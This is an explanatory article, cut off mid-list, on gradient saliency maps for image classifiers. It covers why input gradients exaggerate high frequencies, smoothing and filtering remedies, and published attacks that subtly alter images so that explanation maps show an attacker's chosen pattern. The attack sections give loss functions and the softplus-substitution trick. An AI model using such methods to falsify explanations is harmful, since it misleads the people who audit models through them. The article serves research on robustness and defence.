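# How high-frequency input changes mislead gradient saliency maps, and how smoothness penalties help

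## What a gradient saliency map is and what fooling one means

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to a classifier's prediction. People usually view it as a heatmap beside the image. A gradient saliency map computes these scores from derivatives, so a pixel's score depends on how fast the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Developers use such maps to debug networks, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. The method is more than a decade old and still common. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) attributes its popularity to the fact that it is simple, needs little computation and does not depend on a particular network design.

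These maps are also easy to manipulate. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that produced saliency maps chosen in advance, while keeping the network's output almost constant. The weakness persists, and Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) propose another fix for it in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

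### The classifier

A convolutional image classifier is a stack of layers that turns pixel values into one number per class. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights (a kernel) across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values they cover, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Pooling layers then shrink the result, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

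*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes a network trained on 32 × 32 colour images. It has mostly 3 × 3 kernels, with 96 per layer at first and 192 in later layers, and averages its last layer over all positions to get ten class scores. The network predicts the class with the highest score S_c(x). A final softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(S_c) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

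ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus with parameter β is a version with the corner rounded off:

softplus_β(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β

The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1. Softplus and ReLU differ most at z = 0, by (log 2)/β, so softplus closely matches ReLU when β is large and bends more gently when β is small. The second derivative of softplus peaks at z = 0, where it equals β/4. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it is undefined.

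### The input gradient, computed by hand

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, S_c(x) = w·x + b. There the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the input gradient:

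M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

A single backward pass through the network computes every entry. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Taking absolute values makes the picture cleaner but hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

Gradient × Input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding pixel's value, giving x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

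Take an image of three grey pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the linear model S(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.21.

| Pixel | Value | Input gradient | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.01. Pixel 1 matters most by the input gradient, and pixel 2 matters most by Gradient × Input. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with $100,000 in an investment that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 in one that returns ten times the stake. The gradient (1.05 against 10) shows which investment would return more on an extra dollar. Gradient × Input ($105,000 against $10,000) shows how much of the final capital came from each.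 They call the first local attribution and the second global attribution.

The three-pixel model's input gradient is (3, −1, 0.5) for every image, so changing the image can't change the map. The map can change if the same sum passes through a ReLU, so that the output is ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.21). At the original image the sum is 0.01, just above the ReLU's kink at 0, so the output is 0.01 and the gradient is still (3, −1, 0.5). Darkening pixel 1 from 0.10 to 0.09, about two and a half grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale, lowers the sum to −0.02. The output falls by only 0.01, to 0, but every entry of the gradient becomes 0.

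With softplus (β = 10) instead of ReLU, the same step changes the gradient much less, from about (1.57, −0.52, 0.26) to (1.35, −0.45, 0.23).

Changing the input can make a single unit's saliency map fade or disappear, but cannot change its pattern. Bhusal and colleagues write the gradient of an output of the form H(w·x) as H′(w·x)·w, which is always a multiple of the same weights w. Changing the pattern takes many units with different weights, some of which switch off while others switch on when the image changes slightly. Deep networks have many such units.

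### Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two relatives

The vanishing gradient of an inactive ReLU was a complaint against gradient maps before anyone thought of attacking them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because the function has been flat since x = 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image x′, usually all black, to the image x:

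IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

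Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms, including completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the result that these axioms uniquely identify Integrated Gradients, but cautions that each such proof fixes the family of methods and the path in advance. For fooling, it matters more that none of the axioms compares the maps of two neighbouring images, so a method can satisfy all of them and still be unstable.

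SmoothGrad does its averaging around the image instead of along a path. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

They found that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range usually gave the best-looking maps, and that raising n above 50 made little visible difference. They were motivated by an observation much like the three-pixel calculation. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a very short line from one photograph to another that a person couldn't tell apart from the first. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives still changed sharply.

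Two further methods change the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, lets a signal back through a ReLU only where both the unit's input and the signal arriving from above are positive. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, so that the shares in every layer add up to that score. Ancona and colleagues prove that one variant, the ε-rule, is the same as Gradient × Input in a ReLU network. Their proof does not apply to the variant that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, which uses only positive weights in most layers.

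### Three conditions for fooling

Write g(x) for the network's output on image x, h(x) for its saliency map, and δ for a change to the pixels. The altered image x + δ is a manipulated input if

1. the output is nearly the same, g(x + δ) ≈ g(x);
2. the image looks the same to a person;
3. the map is very different, h(x + δ) far from h(x).

Papers differ in how strictly they define each of these conditions. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) require only that the predicted label stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues require the whole vector of class probabilities to stay approximately constant. This is much harder to achieve, and success is more troubling, because if the label stays the same but the network's confidence drops by half, a new map may reflect a real change in the computation. To keep the input looking the same, researchers mostly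 require a small norm ‖δ‖, which is convenient but only a rough proxy for what people can see. An untargeted attack can change the map in any way, as long as the change is large. A targeted attack must produce a particular map chosen by the attacker. The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues is targeted and adjusts the pixels step by step to reach that map.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann et al., 2019) defines an ordinary adversarial example as a small, often invisible perturbation that changes the classification decision. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an ordinary attack as pushing the image across the boundary between two classes, and an attack on the saliency map as sliding the image along the boundary's contour without crossing it.

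The two kinds of attack can coincide in a very small model. Ghorbani and colleagues note that in a simple network, the direction that most disturbs the map also most disturbs the prediction. The ReLU unit above behaves this way because its output and its gradient both depend on the same sum. The two directions can differ only in a more complex network, so a defence against one attack need not work against the other.

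Fooling in this sense also leaves the network unchanged. Someone who controls the model can instead alter its weights or biases so that unmodified images get misleading maps, and that attack requires different defences.

When a manipulated input changes a saliency map, the gradient is still correct at that input. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore hold that their attacks do not show the interpretation methods to be broken, because the network itself is fragile in this respect. That seems right but incomplete. It explains why faithfulness, the degree to which a map describes the network actually in use, will keep conflicting with stability. But a person reading a heatmap rarely wants to know about one exact point in the space of images. They assume the map holds for the picture they can see, and a manipulated input makes that assumption false.

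### Two senses of "high frequency"

Much of the literature attributes noisy and unstable maps to "high frequencies", a phrase with two meanings. Spatial frequency is how quickly a pattern, such as an image, a saliency map, a convolution kernel or the change δ, varies from one pixel to the next. An evenly grey image has only zero spatial frequency, and a sharp edge adds high ones. Function frequency is how quickly the network's output varies as the whole input moves through the space of possible images. *Frequency Principle* (Xu et al., 2019) calls them image frequency and response frequency, and *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) uses the same distinction to sort earlier research on convolutional networks.

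Spatial frequency and function frequency can each be high while the other is low. A linear model whose weights alternate between +1 and −1 like a chessboard has a saliency map with the highest spatial frequency that the pixel grid allows. But the map is the same for every image, so no change to the input can manipulate it. A model with output sin(300m), where m is the mean brightness of the image, has a very high function frequency, but its map is flat because every pixel gets the same score. This model is easy to fool because brightening the whole image by about 0.01 reverses the sign of every score, and if the output was zero before, it is zero again afterwards.

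The high-frequency noise that Ancona and colleagues report in the heatmaps of a large ImageNet network is high in spatial frequency. Function frequency instead describes the swings that Smilkov and colleagues plotted along a line between two photographs. They conjecture, with some evidence, that these swings cause the speckle. The chessboard model shows that speckle can also arise without swings, in which case a noisy-looking map would be both accurate and stable.

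### Scoring how alike two maps are

Three scores recur in the experiments. Mean squared error is the average of (a_i − b_i)² over all pixels of two arrays a and b, and zero means that they are identical. The Pearson correlation subtracts each array's mean and then measures how closely the two rise and fall together:

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(b_i − b̄)²)

Pearson correlation ignores overall scale, so a map correlates perfectly with a copy of itself in which every value is halved. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two arrays' mean brightness, contrast and correlation within small windows, then averages the results over the image. Identical arrays score 1 on both measures. Dombrowski and colleagues give the range of both as 0 to 1, although either can be negative.

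All three compare pixels at fixed positions, so they heavily penalize small shifts in fine-grained maps. Shifting a map of alternating high and low scores sideways by one pixel changes its correlation with the original from 1 to −1, though a viewer would call the two maps the same. Squared error also depends on how the maps are scaled. Dombrowski and colleagues rescale each map so that its scores sum to one. On a 224 × 224-pixel image, the average score is then about 0.00002, and the squared errors are so small that they are meaningful only relative to one another.

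The meaning of a similarity score also depends on which two arrays it compares. An attacker wants the manipulated image to be similar to the original image, and the manipulated map to be similar to the target map. High similarity between the original and manipulated maps means that the attack failed.

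## Why input gradients exaggerate high frequencies

Differentiating a function amplifies its fast ripples relative to its slow trends, so a ripple too small to affect any prediction can still make up most of the input gradient. This is true of any function that mixes slow and fast variation, including neural networks.

### Differentiation multiplies by frequency

Suppose a network's output depends on one pixel value t and is a sum of sine waves:

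f(t) = Σ a_j sin(ω_j t + φ_j)

Here a_j is the amplitude of a wave, ω_j is its function frequency in radians per unit of pixel value, and φ_j is its starting phase. The derivative is

f′(t) = Σ a_j ω_j cos(ω_j t + φ_j)

Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency ω_j and shifts it by a quarter of a cycle, without changing the frequency. A wave with amplitude 1 and frequency 1 therefore contributes at most 1 to the derivative, while a wave with amplitude 0.001 and frequency 10,000 contributes up to 10. Differentiating again multiplies the amplitude by ω_j again, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) exaggerates high frequencies even more.

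For an image x with many pixels, a wave has the form a sin(w·x + φ), where w contains one number per pixel. Its gradient is a cos(w·x + φ) w, which has the pattern of w across the image and grows with the length of w. A gradient saliency map is a sum of these patterns, and it gives too much weight to the fastest waves because they have the longest w. The patterns don't have to look speckled. For example, the gradient of the mean-brightness model sin(300m) is the same at every pixel.

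### A ripple of one thousandth

Consider a model with two pixels, x and y, and the output

g(x, y) = y + A sin(kx), with A = 0.001 and k = 10,000

For practical purposes, the output is just y. Raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, whereas no change to x can move it by more than 0.002. But the input gradient is

(∂g/∂x, ∂g/∂y) = (Ak cos(kx), 1) = (10 cos(10,000x), 1)

| x | Output | x-gradient | y-gradient |
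|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y | 10 | 1 |
| π/2k ≈ 0.00016 | y + 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| π/k ≈ 0.00031 | y | −10 | 1 |
| 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | y + 0.0001 | −9.9 | 1 |

At x = 0, pixel x looks ten times as important as pixel y. Moving x to π/k leaves the output exactly unchanged but changes the x-gradient from +10 to −10. The new input meets all three conditions for a manipulated input.

A step of 0.0003 is about a twelfth of one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Restricting images to whole grey levels offers little protection, though, because the ripple repeats, so a step of two grey levels has nearly the same effect (last row of the table).

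The starting point isn't unusual either, because the x-gradient is larger in magnitude than the y-gradient at about 94 per cent of x values. The x-gradient can change sign over such a short distance because the second derivative in x reaches Ak² = 100,000.

For small enough changes in x, the ripple is steeper than the trend. But over a step of length h, the ripple's average slope is at most 2A/h, which is only 0.02 for h = 0.1. Which pixel matters more therefore depends on the size of the change.

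### Averaging over noise removes fast waves

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, treat this as a problem in signal processing, where a filter is an operation that strengthens some frequencies relative to others. Many saliency methods average the gradient over altered copies of the image. Let f̂(ω) be the Fourier transform of the network's output, which gives the strength of each function frequency, and let p̂(ω) be the transform of the probability distribution of the altered copies. With ω now in cycles instead of radians, the averaged gradient is

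E[∇f] = ∫ i2πω f̂(ω) p̂(ω) dω

The factor ω comes from differentiation, which makes the gradient a high-pass filter. The factor p̂(ω) comes from averaging, which is a low-pass filter because p̂(ω) shrinks towards zero at high frequencies for any distribution with a density. The plain input gradient uses only the original image, so p̂(ω) equals 1 at every frequency and nothing offsets the growth of ω. A method that both differentiates and averages is a band-pass filter, which suppresses frequencies above and below a middle range.

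A ReLU network's output can grow without limit, in which case it has no ordinary Fourier transform. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that one exists because they study only a small neighbourhood of the image. The sine example needs no such assumption. Averaging its x-gradient over SmoothGrad's noise, with standard deviation σ, gives exactly

Ak cos(kx) · exp(−k²σ²/2)

At x = 0, the scores for the two pixels are as follows.

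| Noise σ | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 0.0002 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 1 |

The ranking reverses at a σ of about 0.0002. More generally, SmoothGrad weights a wave of frequency ω (in radians) by ω exp(−ω²σ²/2), which peaks at ω = 1/σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 0.1 to 0.2, which puts the peak between 5 and 10. If the wave varies with a single pixel's value, one cycle at the peak frequency spans 0.6 to 1.3 times the pixel's full range. At those settings, SmoothGrad would remove the ripple in x completely.

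Integrated Gradients also removes almost all of it. With a baseline of zero, the method gives x a score of A sin(kx), which never exceeds 0.001, and gives y its full value. The tiny score for x still changes sign depending on where the path ends. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the sign of a pixel's averaged gradient can change this way in general, so a pixel with a negative score did not necessarily count against the class.

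### A pixel's rank can depend on the noise setting

In the sine example, more noise gives a better answer, because y obviously matters more than x. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider a harder case in which two pixels contribute equally overall but at different function frequencies. They work with SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages the squares of the gradients. By their formula, a pixel that contributes at frequency ω (in cycles) gets a score proportional to

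ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

With frequencies of 1 and 3, the scores without noise are 1 and 9. At a noise level of σ = 0.1, they are 0.45 and 0.007, and the order reverses at a σ of about 0.06. Neither ranking is more correct, since the pixels are equally important by construction. Someone who tries several noise settings and keeps the most sensible-looking map is therefore choosing a frequency band, probably without realising it. Saliency maps for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, change visibly as the noise level rises.

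The formula for squared gradients is approximate, and it fails for the sine example. It predicts that enough noise will remove the ripple, but the average of (10 cos(kx))² settles at 50 as the noise increases, because squares are never negative and so the positive and negative swings can't cancel. The conclusion about rankings still holds, because the table above shows the same kind of reversal for ordinary SmoothGrad, where the calculation is exact.

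Squaring still did well in their experiments, which used two common tests. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are restored to a blank image, starting with the most important (higher is better). The deletion score measures how much confidence remains as pixels are removed in the same order (lower is better). On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, squaring raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375 and barely changed its deletion score. Choosing the noise level for each image to match the network's spectrum raised insertion further to 0.412 and lowered deletion from 0.209 to 0.170. They also propose SpectralLens, which averages over many noise levels so that no single frequency band determines the ranking.

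### From fast waves to speckled maps

The frequencies in this analysis describe how the output varies with pixel values, not with position in the image, so the analysis does not by itself explain why gradient maps look grainy. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a link. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. If the output changes gradually with pixel values, neighbours should get similar gradients, but if it has a sharp transition, two neighbours can fall on opposite sides of it and get very different ones. The paper's theorem relates the high-frequency end of the network's function spectrum to the high-frequency end of the gradient's spatial spectrum.

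To test this, they trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, changing only the activation function from ReLU to versions of softplus, whose sharpness is set by β. On all three datasets, sharper activations gave gradients with more power at high spatial frequencies. On Imagenette, the expected frequency of the input gradient (its average spatial frequency, weighted by power) was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with softplus at β = 0.9, on the paper's scale.

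That is good evidence that ReLU's kinks contribute to the speckle. The theorem is less certain than the experiment because its proof relies on kernel methods, a simplified mathematical model of neural networks. It also can't apply to every function, as the linear chessboard model shows. Speckle also has other sources, including the way convolutional networks shrink their layers.

### Pooling and striding

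*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) found that saliency maps from gradient-based methods have clearly more power at high spatial frequencies than maps from prediction-based methods. Gradient-based methods include the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Prediction-based methods, such as Occlusion and RISE, hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, without computing a gradient. For each method, the paper averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the maps over 1,000 images, then over all directions, to get one curve of amplitude against spatial frequency. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only from the network's last layers, fell between the two groups.

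This comparison does not show that the extra high frequencies are wrong, because Occlusion and RISE hide fairly large regions at a time, which makes their maps smooth by construction. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise describe coarse masks as another kind of low-pass filter.

Max-pooling adds high frequencies to the gradient by turning even a smooth gradient into isolated spikes. On the backward pass, the whole gradient for each window goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other positions get zero. If a gradient of 4 arrives at a 2 × 2 window, max-pooling passes back one 4 and three 0s, whereas average pooling passes back four 1s.

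Max-pooling also makes the gradient unstable. Suppose the two largest values in a window are 0.500 and 0.499. Raising the smaller one by 0.002 changes the window's output by only 0.001 but moves the entire gradient to the other position. Average pooling avoids this problem because its gradient is the same for every input.

Striding, in which a kernel moves more than one position at a time, causes a related problem. When a kernel three positions wide moves two positions at a time, neighbouring placements overlap at every second input. Those inputs receive gradient from two placements, while the inputs between them receive it from only one. In two dimensions, this uneven coverage produces a chessboard pattern in the gradient.

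Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, measuring its spectrum at every layer. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly level between them. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights showed a similar profile, which indicates that the architecture itself produces these frequencies. A version with average pooling had much less high-frequency power, but it also replaced the strided convolutions, so the comparison does not separate the effects of max-pooling and striding.

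Their experiment on VGG16 is cleaner because the convolutions in this older network have a stride of 1. Max-pooling again added high frequencies, while average pooling reduced them. Setting the max-pooling stride to 1, so that the windows no longer skip positions, also reduced them, but increasing it from 2 to 4 made little difference.

Downsampling adds high frequencies to the input gradient of any convolutional network that uses it, but training also affects how much of the gradient they make up. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) measured how much of the input gradient's log-scaled spectrum lies in the upper half of the spatial frequency range. A flat spectrum, like that of random pixel noise, would score 0.5. Ordinary models averaged about 0.48. Models trained on adversarial examples averaged about 0.28, and one of these, a ResNet-50, scored 0.31 even though it had the usual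 strided layers.

### Filtering the gradient

If much of the high-frequency content is an artefact, removing it should improve the maps. Muzellec and colleagues do this with FORGrad, which takes the Fourier transform of the input gradient, deletes everything above a cut-off frequency and transforms back. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and saliency method, using 1,280 ImageNet validation images, and then tested on 1,280 others. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score (higher is better) before and after filtering.

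| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

RISE, the best prediction-based method on ResNet50, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images. The filtered input gradient took 0.89 seconds, and filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds.

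SmoothGrad gained the most from FORGrad on ResNet50. It already smooths, but its noise averaging removes high function frequencies, while FORGrad removes high spatial frequencies. This difference also explains why a spatial filter can't stabilise the mean-brightness model, whose map is already perfectly even.

The size of the improvement warrants caution because the cut-off was the one that maximised the same score on other images, and filtering made Integrated Gradients worse on ConvNeXt. Filtering also barely changed the input gradient's result on ResNet50 under a different measure, μFidelity, which fell from 0.40 to 0.39. μFidelity measures how well the drop in the output when random sets of pixels are hidden matches those pixels' scores. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in μFidelity, which gave meaningless random maps 0.31 when they were speckled and only 0.14 when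 they were smooth. Their explanation is fair, but it also shows how much the apparent benefit of filtering depends on the choice of measure.

They also tested whether the filtered gradient still predicts how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Its error was close to that of the full gradient and well below that of a shuffled or zero gradient. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative noise. This conclusion is too strong when someone is trying to fool the model, because an attacker can choose an alteration made up only of frequencies above the cut-off, and the filtered gradient predicts that such an alteration won't change the output.

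High frequencies also matter more in some networks than in others. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) built saliency maps from gradients at altered copies of each image, and varied how strongly the copies kept the image's low and high spatial frequencies. The best balance favoured low frequencies for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 but high frequencies for Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T. The insertion score was 19 to 36 per cent lower with the worst balance than with the best. Because these are frequencies in the image and not in the gradient, the result doesn't directly contradict FORGrad, but it is evidence against a general rule that smoother is better.

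### Newer architectures

Vision transformers have less of this problem. They split the image into patches and combine information across them through self-attention, without the repeated pooling of a convolutional network. On Jiang and Chen's measure, ViT-B/16 scored 0.37 and ResNet50 scored 0.55. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found a smaller gap in expected frequency, with 0.222 for ViT-B/16 and 0.263 for ResNet50. SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency by about 0.017 for ResNet50 but only 0.001 for ViT-B/16, which suggests that the transformer's gradient had little for noise averaging to remove. FORGrad's modest gains on ViT are consistent with this.

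The lack of max-pooling is one likely reason. Self-attention may be another, since *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that it acts as a low-pass filter and weakens high frequencies layer by layer. But self-attention can only be part of the answer, because it mixes whole patches. Within a patch, the gradient is a weighted sum of the patterns that the network's first layer has learned, so the map can be no smoother than those patterns allow. ViT-B/16 also uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but when Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues compared transformers with each activation, the architecture mattered more than the activation.

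Newer convolutional networks have the same problem. Muzellec and colleagues found that results for ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that borrows several ideas from transformers, were similar to those for ResNet50. The problem also affects feature visualisation, which uses input gradients to build an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes high-frequency noise as one of that field's central challenges.

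There is little evidence about the effect of model size, as distinct from architecture. None of these studies compares ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters and is small by current standards, with a much larger transformer.

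## How an image is altered to produce a chosen explanation

An attacker can search for an image that produces a chosen saliency map much as a developer trains a network, but by adjusting the pixels and keeping the weights fixed. The first attacks of this kind only disrupted the existing map and did not control what replaced it.

### Changing a map without choosing the result

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers and credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack on an explanation method. The attack searches for the change δ to the image that most alters its saliency map. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε, and the predicted class must stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescale every map so that its absolute scores sum to one, because otherwise an attack could succeed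 just by making the whole map fainter.

Three attacks use different measures of change in the saliency map. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as possible. The third attack raises the total score inside a region the attacker picks. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck, and this attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above it. The attacker can choose where the importance goes in this third attack, but not the pattern it forms.

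All three attacks change the image in small steps. Each step calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the difference, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. After several hundred steps, the attack returns the image whose map changed the most, out of those that kept their class.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They attacked the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by ε. With ε = 8, this noise left on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the maps far more, and Integrated Gradients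 was the hardest to attack.

The 30 per cent figure makes the change seem larger than it is, because the top 1,000 pixels are only about 2 per cent of the image and a modest reshuffling of scores pushes many of them out. Random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, but the mass-centre attack visibly moved them. Users should therefore distrust the exact ranking of individual pixels even when there is no attack, though moving the highlighted region takes a deliberate search.

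Maps for the small images of CIFAR-10 were harder to disrupt, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to the images having fewer pixels. In a model whose output depends only on the weighted sum w·x, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes that sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. If the d weights are equal in size and their squares sum to one, the total is √d. That is 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 one, so an equally faint change shifts the sum seven times as much for the larger image. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pixel count, because the networks also differed between the two datasets.

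### A loss with two terms

Dombrowski and colleagues let the attacker specify the whole map. Given an original image x and a target map hᵗ, their method searches for an image x_adv that minimises

L = ‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the image's current map and the target. The second, weighted by the constant γ, is the squared distance between the current and original outputs, summed over all classes. The search starts from the original photograph, calculates how L changes with each pixel, takes a small step that lowers L, resets any pixel that has left the valid range, and repeats.

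Dombrowski and colleagues require the change δ to be small, but their loss has no term that penalises a large one. The changes stayed small anyway, presumably because the search starts at the original image and finds a suitable map before the image has changed much.

The attacker can match the target map while keeping the output fixed, probably because the image has more adjustable values than these two goals have requirements. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 adjustable values. The target map imposes at most 50,176 requirements, one per pixel, because Dombrowski and colleagues add up the absolute scores of the three colour channels. The output adds another 1,000, one per class. That leaves almost three adjustable values for every requirement. This doesn't prove that a solution exists, let alone one close to the original image, but it shows that the two goals need not conflict.

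For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most disturbs the saliency map and the direction that most disturbs the prediction, and they describe the two as orthogonal. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so we would expect this result if the map's weakness had little to do with the prediction's.

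### Why ReLU blocks the search

To lower the first term of the loss, the search requires the derivative of the map with respect to each pixel. When the map is the input gradient, this derivative is the Hessian, which is zero in a ReLU network except at the kinks. The first term therefore provides no information about how to change the image.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker wants a map of zeros from the three-pixel model used earlier, ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.21). The squared distance between the current map, (3, −1, 0.5), and this target is 10.25. The table shows how the distance changes as pixel 1 gets darker, both for ReLU and for softplus with β = 10.

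| Pixel 1 | Distance with ReLU | Distance with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 10.25 | 2.82 |
| 0.099 | 10.25 | 2.74 |
| 0.097 | 10.25 | 2.59 |
| 0.090 | 0 | 2.08 |

With ReLU, the distance stays at exactly 10.25 until the unit switches off, then drops to zero, so nothing at the starting point indicates that darkening pixel 1 would help. With softplus, the distance falls from the first step, which gives the search a direction to follow. Along the way, the search reaches an image that also switches off the real ReLU.

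Dombrowski and colleagues do the same with a whole network. They replace every ReLU with softplus, keep the weights, and run the search on this smooth copy. They then test the finished image on the original ReLU network and count it as a success only if it also works there. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used this substitution, which they describe in a footnote.

A small β gives the search clear directions to follow, but the smoothed network's maps differ from the real one's. Raising β brings the maps closer together but pushes the second derivatives toward zero except near the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by starting with a smooth softplus and sharpening it during the search. DenseNet-121 needed a sharper softplus than the other networks because its maps otherwise did not resemble the ReLU maps. Gradual sharpening did not help with layer-wise relevance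 propagation, because its rules do not explicitly depend on ReLU's second derivative.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid the substitution by explaining the logarithm of the class probability instead of the class score. The softmax function is curved, so second derivatives exist even in a ReLU network. The map for class c becomes

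∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_j p_j ∇S_j

where p_j is the probability of class j. This is convenient, but it gives the attacker less help than softplus does. As long as no ReLU switches, the score gradients ∇S_j are constant and only the probabilities can vary. The search therefore learns how to change the map by changing the output, which is exactly what it is supposed to hold still, and learns nothing about which ReLUs are close to switching. Tests of ReLU networks that rely on this shortcut could understate how far a softplus-guided attack would get.

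### Results on VGG-16 and other older networks

Dombrowski and colleagues ran their main experiments on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They attacked six saliency methods:

- the input gradient
- Gradient × Input
- Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backpropagation
- layer-wise relevance propagation
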